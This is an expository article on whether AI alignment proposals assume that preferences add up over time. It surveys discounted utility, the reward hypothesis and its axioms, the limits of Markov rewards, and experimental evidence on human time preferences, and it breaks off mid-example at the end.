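# Which AI alignment proposals assume that preferences add up over time

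## What does it mean for preferences to add up over time?

Preferences add up over time when the value of a whole course of events is the sum of the values of its parts, sometimes with later parts counting for less. Economists have modelled saving and spending this way since 1937. The same sum defines the usual goal in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Adding values this way assumes that the value of each period doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Many ordinary preferences don't fit this assumption. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. For that person, the value of a glass tonight depends on whether they had one yesterday.

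This matters for AI safety because a safety proof covers only agents whose goals have the form it assumes. Suppose a researcher proves that an agent which maximises a sum of rewards will let its operators switch it off. If the people who deploy the system care instead about its worst moment, or about reaching some fixed level and then stopping, the theorem no longer applies, though its conclusion might still be true. Proposals also differ in how much they depend on the sum. Some cannot be defined without per-period rewards. For others, the definition and the proof still hold without a sum and only the computation becomes impractical, which is a much less serious problem.

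### Histories, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes an agent (the learner and decision-maker) that interacts with an environment over a series of time steps. At each step the agent observes the environment's *state* and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and enters a new state. In one example, a robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also return to base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Running the battery flat earns −3, because somebody has to rescue the robot.

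A *history*, or *trajectory*, is the full sequence of states and actions. In one short history, the robot starts on high charge, searches and finds two cans. It searches again, finds one can and drops to low charge. It then recharges, searches once more and finds three cans. Its rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 3. The *return* is their sum, 6.

Usually later rewards count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each further step into the future, so that the return becomes

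G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the robot's history is worth 2 + 0.9 + 0 + 2.19, or about 5.09. Sutton and Barto's reason for discounting is mostly mathematical. Without discounting, an agent that runs forever has an infinite return whether it receives 1 or 2 at every step, which makes the two cases hard to compare. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 20. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent *myopic*.

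A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical model made up of the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto point out that this is a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. A reward can also be Markov, if it depends only on the current step. The soda-can rewards are Markov because a can earns 1 whether it is the first of the day or the fiftieth.

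A Markov world doesn't require goals to be sums of rewards. Someone might accept that the present state holds everything relevant to predicting the future and still care about how that state came about. The most general way to write down a goal is a *utility over histories*, a function u(h) that gives each whole history one number, without assuming anything about how the periods combine. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from utilities of this kind and adds axioms until the utility takes the form of a sum. One of these axioms is *memorylessness*, the condition that the past never changes the ranking of possible futures from a given state, and even that is weaker than additivity.

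If each of ten periods can go well or badly, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, and an unrestricted u(h) needs a number for each. A sum needs only twenty numbers, one for each outcome in each period, which explains much of its appeal. Sutton and Barto define the return, in general, as some function of the reward sequence, with the plain sum as the simplest case. Their reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Whether this holds depends on which preferences a sum can represent.

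### Samuelson's formula

The economists' version is older. In 1937 Paul Samuelson published a five-page article, "A Note on Measurement of Utility", which introduced what economists now call the discounted-utility model. In its modern form, a person values a stream of consumption c₀, c₁, c₂, … at

U = Σ γᵗ u(cₜ)

where u(cₜ) is the utility of consuming cₜ in period t. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write γ as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the person's discount rate, so that a rate of 5 per cent a year gives a γ of about 0.95. Write r for u(c), shift the numbering by one, and this is the reinforcement learner's return.

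The per-period function u is usually curved, since a tenth sandwich in the same period adds less than the first. Preferences can still add up over time, because u is applied to each period separately and the results are then summed. Additivity can fail only when a curved function is applied to quantities from more than one period together.

According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021), Samuelson wanted to measure utility on a scale where the size of differences means something, and he used choices over time as an experimental device rather than setting out to explain them. If we assume that a person spreads a fixed income over a period to maximise the discounted sum of utility (an integral, in Samuelson's continuous-time version), we can infer the shape of their utility function u from their spending. Adding utilities across periods requires this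 kind of scale, because knowing the order of outcomes within each period is not enough. For example, if all we know about u is that more is better, then u(c) = c and u(c) = √c describe a single period equally well. But over two periods without discounting, the first ranks (0, 9) above (4, 4), by 9 to 8, while the second ranks (4, 4) above (0, 9), by 4 to 3.

Samuelson had little faith in the formula and ended the article with the "serious limitations" of the analysis. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such an integral, since this requires that at every instant "satisfaction depends only upon the consumption at that time". Samuelson also disavowed any connection between this utility and welfare, so the model was neither a description of how people behave nor advice on how they should. Frederick and colleagues report that economists adopted it almost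 at once as both, and attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound-interest formula.

The formula has one attraction, which Samuelson noticed. With a constant discount rate, a person who prefers a plan at the start will still prefer it when the time comes to carry it out. This is called *dynamic consistency*. It holds because each period counts γ times as much as the one before it, whether the pair is a day away or ten years away, so the trade-off between them stays the same as they draw near.

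### Separability and additivity

Frederick and colleagues illustrate Samuelson's formula with a diner choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight. Under the formula, the choice should not depend on whether the diner ate Italian last night or expects to tomorrow. Preferences are *time-separable* when the ranking of outcomes in some periods does not depend on what happens in the other periods. To test for this, one can take two histories that agree in some periods, change the shared part in the same way in both, and check whether their ranking stays the same.

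The test has to allow for differences in several periods at once. Schwarz calls preferences weakly separable if they pass when the two options differ in only one place, and strongly separable if they pass however many places differ. Time-separability here means the strong version. Some preferences fail even the weak one. For example, someone who wants days to be alike might prefer (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8) but (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2), so whether a 2 or an 8 is better on the last day depends on the first three days.

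Preferences are *additive* if a sum of per-period utilities, possibly discounted, can represent them. Additive preferences are always separable, because when two options are the same in some periods, the terms for those periods cancel when the options are compared. The converse is much less obvious, but Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that separable preferences are also additive if at least three periods matter and some technical conditions hold.

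Whether preferences are additive depends on how they rank histories, not on the formula used to express that ranking. For example, an investor who ranks histories by the product of each year's growth factors has additive preferences as long as nothing is left to chance, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and taking logarithms leaves the order unchanged. Showing that a preference is not additive requires a case in which the separability test fails.

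### Four preferences that break the sum

Four examples cover most of the ways a goal can differ from a sum of rewards. They omit discounting to keep the arithmetic short.

| Preference | Utility of a history | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Σ v(cₜ − αcₜ₋₁), with v curved | A diner for whom yesterday's meal sets today's standard |
| Worst moment | min rₜ | A passenger who judges a drive by its most dangerous second |
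| Curved total | g(Σ rₜ), with g curved | A saver for whom each extra pound matters less than the last |
| Threshold | 1 if Σ rₜ ≥ K, otherwise 0 | A debtor who needs a fixed sum by Friday |

The idea of habit formation comes from economics. Selden (2014), in *Habit Formation and Risk Preference Dependence*, traces it to work by Duesenberry in the 1950s and gives its simplest form as u(c₁) + u(c₂ − αc₁), where α sets how strongly past consumption raises the standard for the present. Suppose u is the square root, α = 0.5, and there is no consumption before period 1. The agent can consume either 2 in period 1 and 6 in period 2, or 4 in both.

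If the agent consumed nothing in period 1, it has no habit to satisfy in period 2. The plan (2, 6) gives √2 in period 2 and √(6 − 1) = √5 in period 3, for a total of 3.65. The plan (4, 4) gives √4 in period 2 and √(4 − 2) = √2 in period 3, for a total of 3.41, so the agent prefers (2, 6).

If the agent consumed 4 in period 1, it enters period 2 with a standard of 2. Consuming 2 only meets that standard and yields nothing, so (2, 6) is now worth √0 + √5 = 2.24. The agent prefers (4, 4), which is worth √2 + √2 = 2.83.

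Period 1 also has a utility (0 in the first case, 2 in the second), but in each case it is the same for both plans, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The plans are also the same in both cases. Only the shared past differs, and that reverses their ranking, which makes these preferences *path-dependent*. No choice of per-period utilities can represent them as a sum, because the value of 2 in period 2 plus the value of 6 in period 3 would have to be both larger and smaller than the combined value of 4 in each of those periods.

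This result depends on v being curved. With v(x) = x, the three-period total simplifies to 0.5c₁ + 0.5c₂ + c₃, an ordinary weighted sum. Each unit consumed lowers the next period's utility by exactly half a unit, so one can subtract that loss from the period that caused it. The plan (2, 6) then beats (4, 4) by the same margin whatever came before. With a curved v, the loss depends on how much the agent consumes later, so there is no fixed amount to subtract. *Consumption Models with Habit Formation*, a set of lecture notes from Johns Hopkins University, makes the related point that habit utility is not time-separable in the original sense but becomes so once the habit itself counts as part of the state.

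The worst-moment preference behaves differently, because when outcomes are certain, past rewards can remove the agent's preference between two futures but never reverse it. Suppose the agent is choosing between future rewards of (1, 9) and (4, 4). After a first reward of 5, the worst moments are 1 and 4, so it prefers (4, 4). After a first reward of 0, the worst moment is 0 either way, so it is indifferent. This is awkward in a safety goal, since an agent that has already had one disaster has no reason to avoid a second that is no worse. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the worst-moment preference among the goals that a discounted sum cannot express, with self-driving cars and network routing as uses. It also shows that computation is not the obstacle, because an algorithm can update a minimum one reward at a time, much as it updates a sum.

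If g always rises, g(Σ rₜ) ranks histories exactly as Σ rₜ does, so using a curved function of the total makes a difference only when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose g is the square root and the agent can choose between a sure reward of 4 and a coin toss between 0 and 10. Starting from a total of zero, the sure reward is worth √4 = 2 and the gamble averages 1.58, so the agent takes the sure reward. Starting from a total of 20, the sure reward is worth √24 = 4.90 and the gamble averages 4.97, so the agent gambles. Past rewards can therefore change the agent's appetite for risk, except when g is exponential, because then the past total only rescales every option by the same factor. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) studies goals of this kind and notes that for many of them, no fixed rule that looks only at the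 current state is optimal. It therefore also gives the agent a running record of its past rewards.

The threshold is the extreme case, where a single step replaces the smooth curve. Suppose the agent needs a total of 10 and has one move left. It can take a sure 1 or toss a coin to win 5 or nothing. If it has 9, it takes the 1 and is certain to succeed. If it has 5, the sure 1 would leave it short, so it tosses the coin. If it already has 10 and can't lose any, it has no preference between the two options, or between any other futures available to it.

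## Which preferences can a sum of rewards represent?

The *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, is the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a prescribed action for every state, the hypothesis is trivially true. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, a designer can give the agent a reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other.

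That reward makes every departure from the prescription equally bad. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that a reward should also rank imperfect *policies* (rules for choosing actions), because training rarely finds the best one in a complicated environment. A delivery robot that will never drive perfectly should still prefer scraping a fence to hitting a pedestrian. The harder version of the hypothesis therefore treats a goal as a ranking of all histories and of gambles between them.

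### From any ranking to a sum

A gamble over histories is called a *lottery*. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for ranking lotteries. *Completeness* means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. *Independence* means that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C. *Continuity* means that if B ranks between A and C, then some weighted coin toss between A and C is as good as B.

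An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by the average value of some utility function u. The ranking determines u except for its zero point and unit size. If the outcomes are whole histories, the axioms guarantee only a utility over histories, u(h), so the best policy may depend on the entire past.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh then add memorylessness, which they apply to lotteries: after any history that ends in a state s, the agent must rank lotteries over what comes next as if it were starting fresh from s. Utility then has the form

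u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

where t is a single step, τ is whatever follows it, and t·τ is the two joined together. The proof is short. The agent ranks futures the same way with or without t in front of them, so u(τ) and u(t·τ) are two utility functions for one ranking. They can differ only in their zero and their units. The shift in the zero is the reward r(t), and the change of units is a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that comes later.

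An investor who starts with £1 and wants the highest expected final wealth has preferences of this kind. Each step multiplies the investor's wealth by a growth factor g. If u is final wealth minus 1, so that doing nothing is worth zero, then r = g − 1 and m = g. Past gains change how much money is at stake but not which investments the investor prefers from then on. Taking logarithms makes these preferences additive only when outcomes are certain, because ranking gambles by average wealth can give a different order from ranking them by the average logarithm of wealth.

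Additivity removes the multiplier. Suppose two lotteries each have a branch of probability p, and both branches begin with the same history. Additivity requires the ranking of the lotteries to stay the same if we replace this shared history in both branches with another that ends in the same state, whatever the other branches contain. Memorylessness requires this only when the other branches are the same in both lotteries.

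To see why m must now equal 1, let τ be a continuation whose utility isn't zero, and let ε be the empty history, in which nothing further happens and utility is zero. Write ~ for "exactly as good as". A fair coin toss between τ and ε is the same lottery whichever comes first:

½τ + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½τ

Additivity allows us to put the step t in front of the first branch on each side:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ

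Replacing each history with its utility and doubling both sides gives

r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ)

The rewards cancel, and since u(τ) isn't zero, m(t) = 1. (If nothing that could follow t has any utility, the multiplier makes no difference and may as well be 1.)

The investor fails at the second line. If t and τ each double the money, the left side is a coin toss between £4 and £1, which averages £2.50, and the right side is £2 for certain. The investor prefers the left side, which puts both doublings on the same branch, but an additive agent has to be indifferent between the two.

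Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's sum has no discount factor, but they recover one by letting the process end early. If the process continues after each step with probability γ, a reward's expected value is multiplied by γ for each step of delay.

Their strictest condition is *path-obliviousness*, under which utility depends only on a history's first state, s, and last state, s′. Utility is then φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ assigns a number to each state. Chess fits this condition because a win counts the same however the player got there, but figure skating doesn't because the judges score the whole performance.

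### Which history should wait?

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) replaces memorylessness and additivity with a single axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, which is easiest to follow when γ = 1. Suppose a fair coin will decide between two histories, and the agent must add one extra step to the start of one of them. The agent will go through that step with probability ½ whichever history it picks, so its choice affects only which history is delayed. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two options, even if one history is far better than the other. For example, if the extra step is an hour in a queue and the histories are a holiday and a visit to the dentist, the agent must not mind whether the queue comes before the holiday or before the dentist.

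Most people would rather delay the dentist, and a γ below 1 allows for this by adjusting the odds. For any step t and any lotteries A and B, the full axiom is

1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B ~ 1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A

With γ = 0.5, the delayed lottery gets a probability of 2/3 and the other gets 1/3. The delay halves the first lottery's value, and giving it twice the probability of the other offsets this.

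Bowling and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. They have also published a computer-checked version of the proof. The axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any positive number. The theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step, but Samuelson's formula and the usual return in reinforcement learning require the same γ at every step.

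### Why the economists' theorems don't carry over

By Debreu's theorem, separable preferences are additive when at least three periods matter. The theorem applies to a *product space*, where any outcome in one period can occur with any outcome in the others. Streams of consumption form a product space, because any breakfast can be followed by any lunch.

*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) showed that simple postulates about the utility of consumption programmes that run forever imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. One postulate, *stationarity*, is close to memorylessness. If two programmes have the same first period, removing that period and starting the rest one period earlier must not change their ranking. Another, which HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists as *non-complementarity*, requires that the ranking of first-period outcomes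 not depend on what follows, and that the ranking of futures not depend on the first period.

These postulates alone don't guarantee a sum. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, credits Koopmans with starting the study of recursive utility, in which the value of a programme depends on present consumption and the value of the rest. These two need not be added together. Lotteries narrow the options, because a rule that respects averages has to treat the value of the future linearly, as r + m·u does. Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's postulates to lotteries and obtained stronger results about the form of the utility function.

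Trajectories don't form a product space, because each step has to begin in the state where the previous one ended. A soda-can robot whose charge has just dropped to low can't start its next search at high charge. Many of the swaps in a separability test would therefore create impossible histories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say this is why they need stronger axioms than the earlier theorems used. Lotteries supply the missing comparisons, because two histories can be the outcomes of a coin toss even if neither could follow the other.

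### Where the four preferences fail

The habit, worst-moment, curved-total and threshold preferences can each be represented by a utility function over histories, so an agent that maximises the expected value of that function satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In general, however, these preferences all violate memorylessness.

| Preference | How the past changes the ranking of futures |
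|---|---|
| Habit | Having consumed 4 instead of nothing reverses the choice between (2, 6) and (4, 4) |
| Worst moment | A past reward of 0 makes (1, 9) and (4, 4) equally good |
| Curved total (square root) | A past total of 20 instead of 0 reverses the choice between a sure 4 and a coin toss for 10 |
| Threshold of 10 | A past total of 5 instead of 9 reverses the choice between a sure 1 and a coin toss for 5 |

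Preferences that depend on the past can be made memoryless by adding a suitable record of the past to the state. Haskell identifies the smallest record that works for a broad class of these preferences.

The exception is a curved total with an exponential curve. Suppose the utility of a total x is 1 − e^(−x), a standard way to model an aversion to risk. If the first step pays x, then

u(t·τ) = (1 − e^(−x)) + e^(−x)u(τ)

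This has the memoryless form, with a multiplier of e^(−x), so the preference violates only additivity. If rewards are never negative, the multiplier is never above 1, and the preference meets Bowling and colleagues' conditions. But Skalse and Abate find that no curved function of the return, including exponential functions, can be expressed as a Markov reward. The results are compatible because Skalse and Abate hold the discount factor fixed while Bowling and colleagues let it vary with each step, so some disagreement about the reward hypothesis is about what counts as a sum.

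### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from tasks instead of axioms. It considers three ways a designer could specify a task in a finite environment: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that some combination of task and environment has no Markov reward that expresses the task.

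One of their examples has two states and two actions, a and b, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whichever action it takes. Under any reward, the value of a policy is then one number for its action in the first state plus another for its action in the second. The values of the acceptable policies, ab and ba, therefore add up to the same total as those of the unacceptable ones, aa and bb, so ab and ba can't both be better than both of the others. No reward can represent "always move in the same direction" on a grid for a similar reason, because whether north is the right move from one square depends on what the agent does on the others.

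Bowling and colleagues attribute the two-state failure to temporal γ-indifference. They are less concerned about another example, in which the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so a goal about histories gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose tasks at random, so these results don't measure how often they would run into the problem, but they suggest the counterexamples aren't isolated cases.

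Other ways of specifying goals can handle some of these cases. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the two-state ranking can be expressed with reward machines, which give the reward a small memory, and with linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "A eventually happens". But linear temporal logic cannot express every ranking, and the ones it misses include some that Markov rewards can express.

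Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace several rewards only when the combined goal is a weighted sum of them. A single reward therefore can't represent the goal of maximising the worst-performing reward, or the number of rewards that reach a set level, except in degenerate cases.

Even a weighted sum fails when the goals have different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that values play (worth 0.5 a day, discounted at γ = 0.5) and work (worth 0.3 a day, discounted at γ = 0.9). Working every day is worth 3.00. Playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18, so the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and puts work off again. If this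 continues, it plays forever, which is worth only 1.00. Judged from the first day, the value of each plan is still a sum over days, but to carry out the best plan, the agent has to remember that it has already played for a day.

### What the axioms give up

Even the first step, from a ranking to a utility over histories, leaves out some preferences. Pitis objects to starting from preferences over trajectories because people often judge what happened partly by what could have happened instead. Skalse and Abate study tasks that depend on what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A record of what the agent did doesn't show what it was able to do, and they prove that scalar Markov rewards typically can't express these tasks.

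*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) focuses on completeness and independence. Completeness requires that any two goods can be compared, but some philosophers think happiness and justice can't be. Independence rules out the Allais paradox, a common pattern in human choices in which people prefer a safe prize to a riskier, larger one but switch when both prizes become unlikely. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want designers to know that writing down a Markov reward commits them to all five axioms, and to be open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't want the field to abandon rewards.

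Limits on average harm also conflict with independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for goals that maximise one reward subject to a constraint on another. Suppose a cleaning robot must clean as much as it can while breaking at most one object a day on average. Plan A cleans 10 rooms and breaks one object, plan B cleans 20 and breaks two, and plan C cleans 5 and breaks none. A beats B, because B exceeds the limit. But a coin toss between B and C averages 12.5 rooms and one breakage, which is within the limit, so it beats a toss between A and C, which averages 7.5 rooms. Mixing in C has reversed the ranking, which independence forbids. If the coin lands on B, the robot breaks two objects, and this counts as meeting the limit only because the coin could have landed on C. That seems a good reason to be wary of the constraint, and it gives the axiom some support here.

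How many preferences the independence axiom rules out also depends on which gambles it covers. Some training methods give agents a bonus for keeping their behaviour random. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), this bonus is compatible with independence if the axiom applies only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising.

Preferences violate continuity if they treat one outcome as so bad that no gain could justify even a tiny chance of it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity but keeps a version of memorylessness that also allows for events after which nothing matters. Each reward then becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, with safety first. A later number counts only when all the earlier ones are tied. The utility is still the current reward plus the rescaled utility of the future,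 but the rescaling uses a matrix instead of a single number. With a constant discount factor, it is an ordinary discounted sum of these lists. A goal can therefore put safety above everything else and still add up over time, but an agent with that goal would give up any amount of useful work for the smallest reduction in risk.

### The defence for engineered tasks

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that if the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. This argument is weak for preferences in general, because someone can care about the past without needing it to make predictions. It is much stronger for an engineered task, where the designer chooses both the state and the goal. For example, a company that collects soda cans has no reason to value the fiftieth can differently because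 the morning went badly.

Experiments show that people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but this doesn't settle whether a sum of rewards can represent their goals. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of whoever pursues it, so someone who chooses inconsistently might still be able to state a consistent goal. Their theorem assumes that a consistent goal can be stated, which is more plausible for a warehouse robot than for a person's whole life.

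Another reason to use Markov rewards is that they suit *dynamic programming*, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Abel and Ho (2026) observe in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that much of the history of rewards has more to do with this computational convenience than with what rewards can express. They list satisficing as a more expressive alternative to Markov reward, but leave open whether dynamic programming can handle it.

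A designer can sometimes check whether a Markov reward can represent a task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues give algorithms that take a task and a finite environment and, in polynomial time, either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. The designer has to know the environment to use them. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them.

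## Do people's preferences add up over time?

A designer can give a can-collecting robot a goal that adds up over time, because the designer chooses the goal. When a system learns its goal from people, a sum may not fit their preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that two common methods model people as roughly maximising a sum of rewards over time: inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which infers them from people's judgments. Economists and psychologists have tested this assumption in several ways. It often fails, although some of the best-known evidence against it is compatible with a sum.

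### Saving the best for last

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free restaurant dinners. A fancy French restaurant was preferred to a local Greek one by 86 per cent. Of these, 80 per cent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when the choice was between French then Greek and Greek then French, 57 per cent put the French dinner last. The same thing happened when the other dinner was at home. Most of them would have been eating at home anyway, so this choice differed only in its description from the choice between having the French dinner in one month or two.

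No single set of weights fits both answers, since one requires the earlier month to count more and the other requires it to count less. But either answer alone fits a weighted sum. Someone who always wants the best last can have additive preferences with weights that rise over time. Studies in which people prefer rising wages or fading discomfort are therefore evidence against impatience, but they don't show that preferences fail to add up.

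Another of Loewenstein and Prelec's questions does test additivity. They asked 51 visitors to a Chicago museum to plan five Saturday nights, with a French dinner on either the first or the third and dinner at home on the rest. Of these visitors, 88 per cent chose the third Saturday. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, only 49 per cent did, so at least 20 of the 51 must have switched. If preferences were additive, the lobster dinner wouldn't affect the choice, because it is the same in both plans. The simplest habit formula, in which only the previous period sets the standard, can't explain the switch either, because the two fancy dinners are never on neighbouring Saturdays.

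Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation is that people like improvement but also like to spread good things out. For each period t, let dₜ be the utility a person would have received by then if the total were spread evenly, minus what they have actually received. A positive dₜ means that the better part is still to come. The value of a sequence is

Σuₜ + βΣdₜ + σΣ|dₜ|

where β measures the taste for improvement and a negative σ penalises unevenness. If σ is zero the preference is additive, because each dₜ is itself a weighted sum of utilities. The absolute value is what breaks the sum. Suppose dinner at home is worth 0, French 1 and lobster 2, with β = 0.2 and σ = −0.4. Over three weekends, (0, 1, 0) beats (1, 0, 0) by 0.73 to 0.40, but with lobster at the end (1, 0, 2) beats (0, 1, 2) by 2.8 to 2.6.

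### How an episode ends

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the long one.

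The two trials are identical for the first 60 seconds. For the next 30, the hand is dry in the short trial and in cold water in the long one. Anyone who prefers a dry hand and has separable preferences should choose the short trial. The students' choices fit the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. The worst moment was about the same in both trials, and the long one ended better.

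In *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested the idea on 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the tip of the instrument in place briefly at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale) and were somewhat more likely to come back for another. The effect is small and concerns how people remember an episode, which may not be a good guide to what they want.

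### Habit and addiction

In the habit formula v(cₜ − αcₜ₋₁), preferences are additive when α, the strength of habit, is 0. Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 estimates of habit strength from 81 studies and found a mean of 0.4. Studies that use data on whole economies give about 0.6, while studies of individual households or people give about 0.1. If a household spent £100 in the last period, an α of 0.6 means that £60 of this period's spending only meets the standard the household is used to. With an α of 0.1, that amount is £10, so preferences are close to additive.

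The gap was still 0.5 after Havranek and colleagues controlled for 30 features of the studies. National spending can respond slowly for reasons other than habit, such as households taking time to notice that their circumstances have changed, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to preferences. Zhou (2019) estimates that habits lose about two thirds of their strength in a year.

Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) applies a similar idea to single goods. Utility depends on current consumption and on a stock of past consumption, which grows with use and decays without it. For an addictive good, a larger stock makes the next dose more valuable. A smoker who understands this will cut down today after learning that cigarettes will cost more next year, because smoking now makes them harder to give up later. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) found this pattern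 in American cigarette sales. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same kind of test to milk and found that it looked addictive too, which suggests that the method is prone to false positives in aggregate data.

### Payments that rise and fall together

In a more direct test, a coin toss pays either €5 or €10 today, and another payment of €5 or €10 follows in four weeks. The second payment can match the first, be the other amount, or depend on a separate toss. Someone who maximises an expected sum of utilities must be indifferent between these three options, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the odds at each date, and those are 50–50 in all three.

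Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, asked 256 students in Rotterdam what guaranteed sum today they would value as much as each arrangement. On average, the students valued opposite payments more than matching ones, by 6 to 8 per cent of the value of independent payments. Roughly a third were indifferent to how the payments were linked, as additive preferences predict, and a minority preferred matching payments. Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, found widespread violations of the same prediction in another experiment with risky payments at different dates.

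These experiments have a weakness that the restaurant questions don't, because a student can save €10 instead of spending it on the day it arrives. Matching payments make the total risky, and someone with additive preferences over consumption could dislike that risk, though it shouldn't matter much when only a few euros are at stake. The restaurant dinners were hypothetical, but a dinner can't be saved for later.

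Rohde and Yu also report that most of their students violate expected utility over histories, even when the utility need not be additive. Under any such utility, a person who prefers independent payments to matching ones also prefers opposite payments to independent ones. Only 32 to 42 per cent of the students had the same attitude in both comparisons. Some of this may be noise, because both comparisons use the same valuation of the independent payments. A student who overstates that value will seem to dislike both matching and opposite payments.

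### Caring when the news arrives

When utilities add up, the curvature of u controls two things at once: how much a person dislikes risk, and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lists this among the limitations of additive preferences, which it notes that data have rejected in many settings. Kreps and Porteus (1978) developed a form of recursive utility that relaxes the link, and Epstein and Zin (1989) gave it the form that economists now use most:

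Vₜ = [(1 − γ)cₜ^(1−b) + γMₜ^(1−b)]^(1/(1−b))

Mₜ = (E[Vₜ₊₁^(1−a)])^(1/(1−a))

Here Vₜ is the value of a plan from period t onwards, and E is an average over what might happen. Mₜ is the *certainty equivalent* of the future, meaning the sure value that is as good as the gamble the person faces. The number a measures dislike of risk, and b measures dislike of uneven consumption. If a = b, the formula reduces to the usual expected discounted sum. If nothing is uncertain, Mₜ is Vₜ₊₁, and the formula ranks plans as a discounted sum would, whatever a and b are.

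When a and b differ, it matters when uncertainty is resolved. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a person who consumes 5 in the first period and either 10 or nothing in the second, with equal odds. Take γ = 0.5, a = 0.5 and b = 0, and let the value of the second period equal what the person consumes in it.

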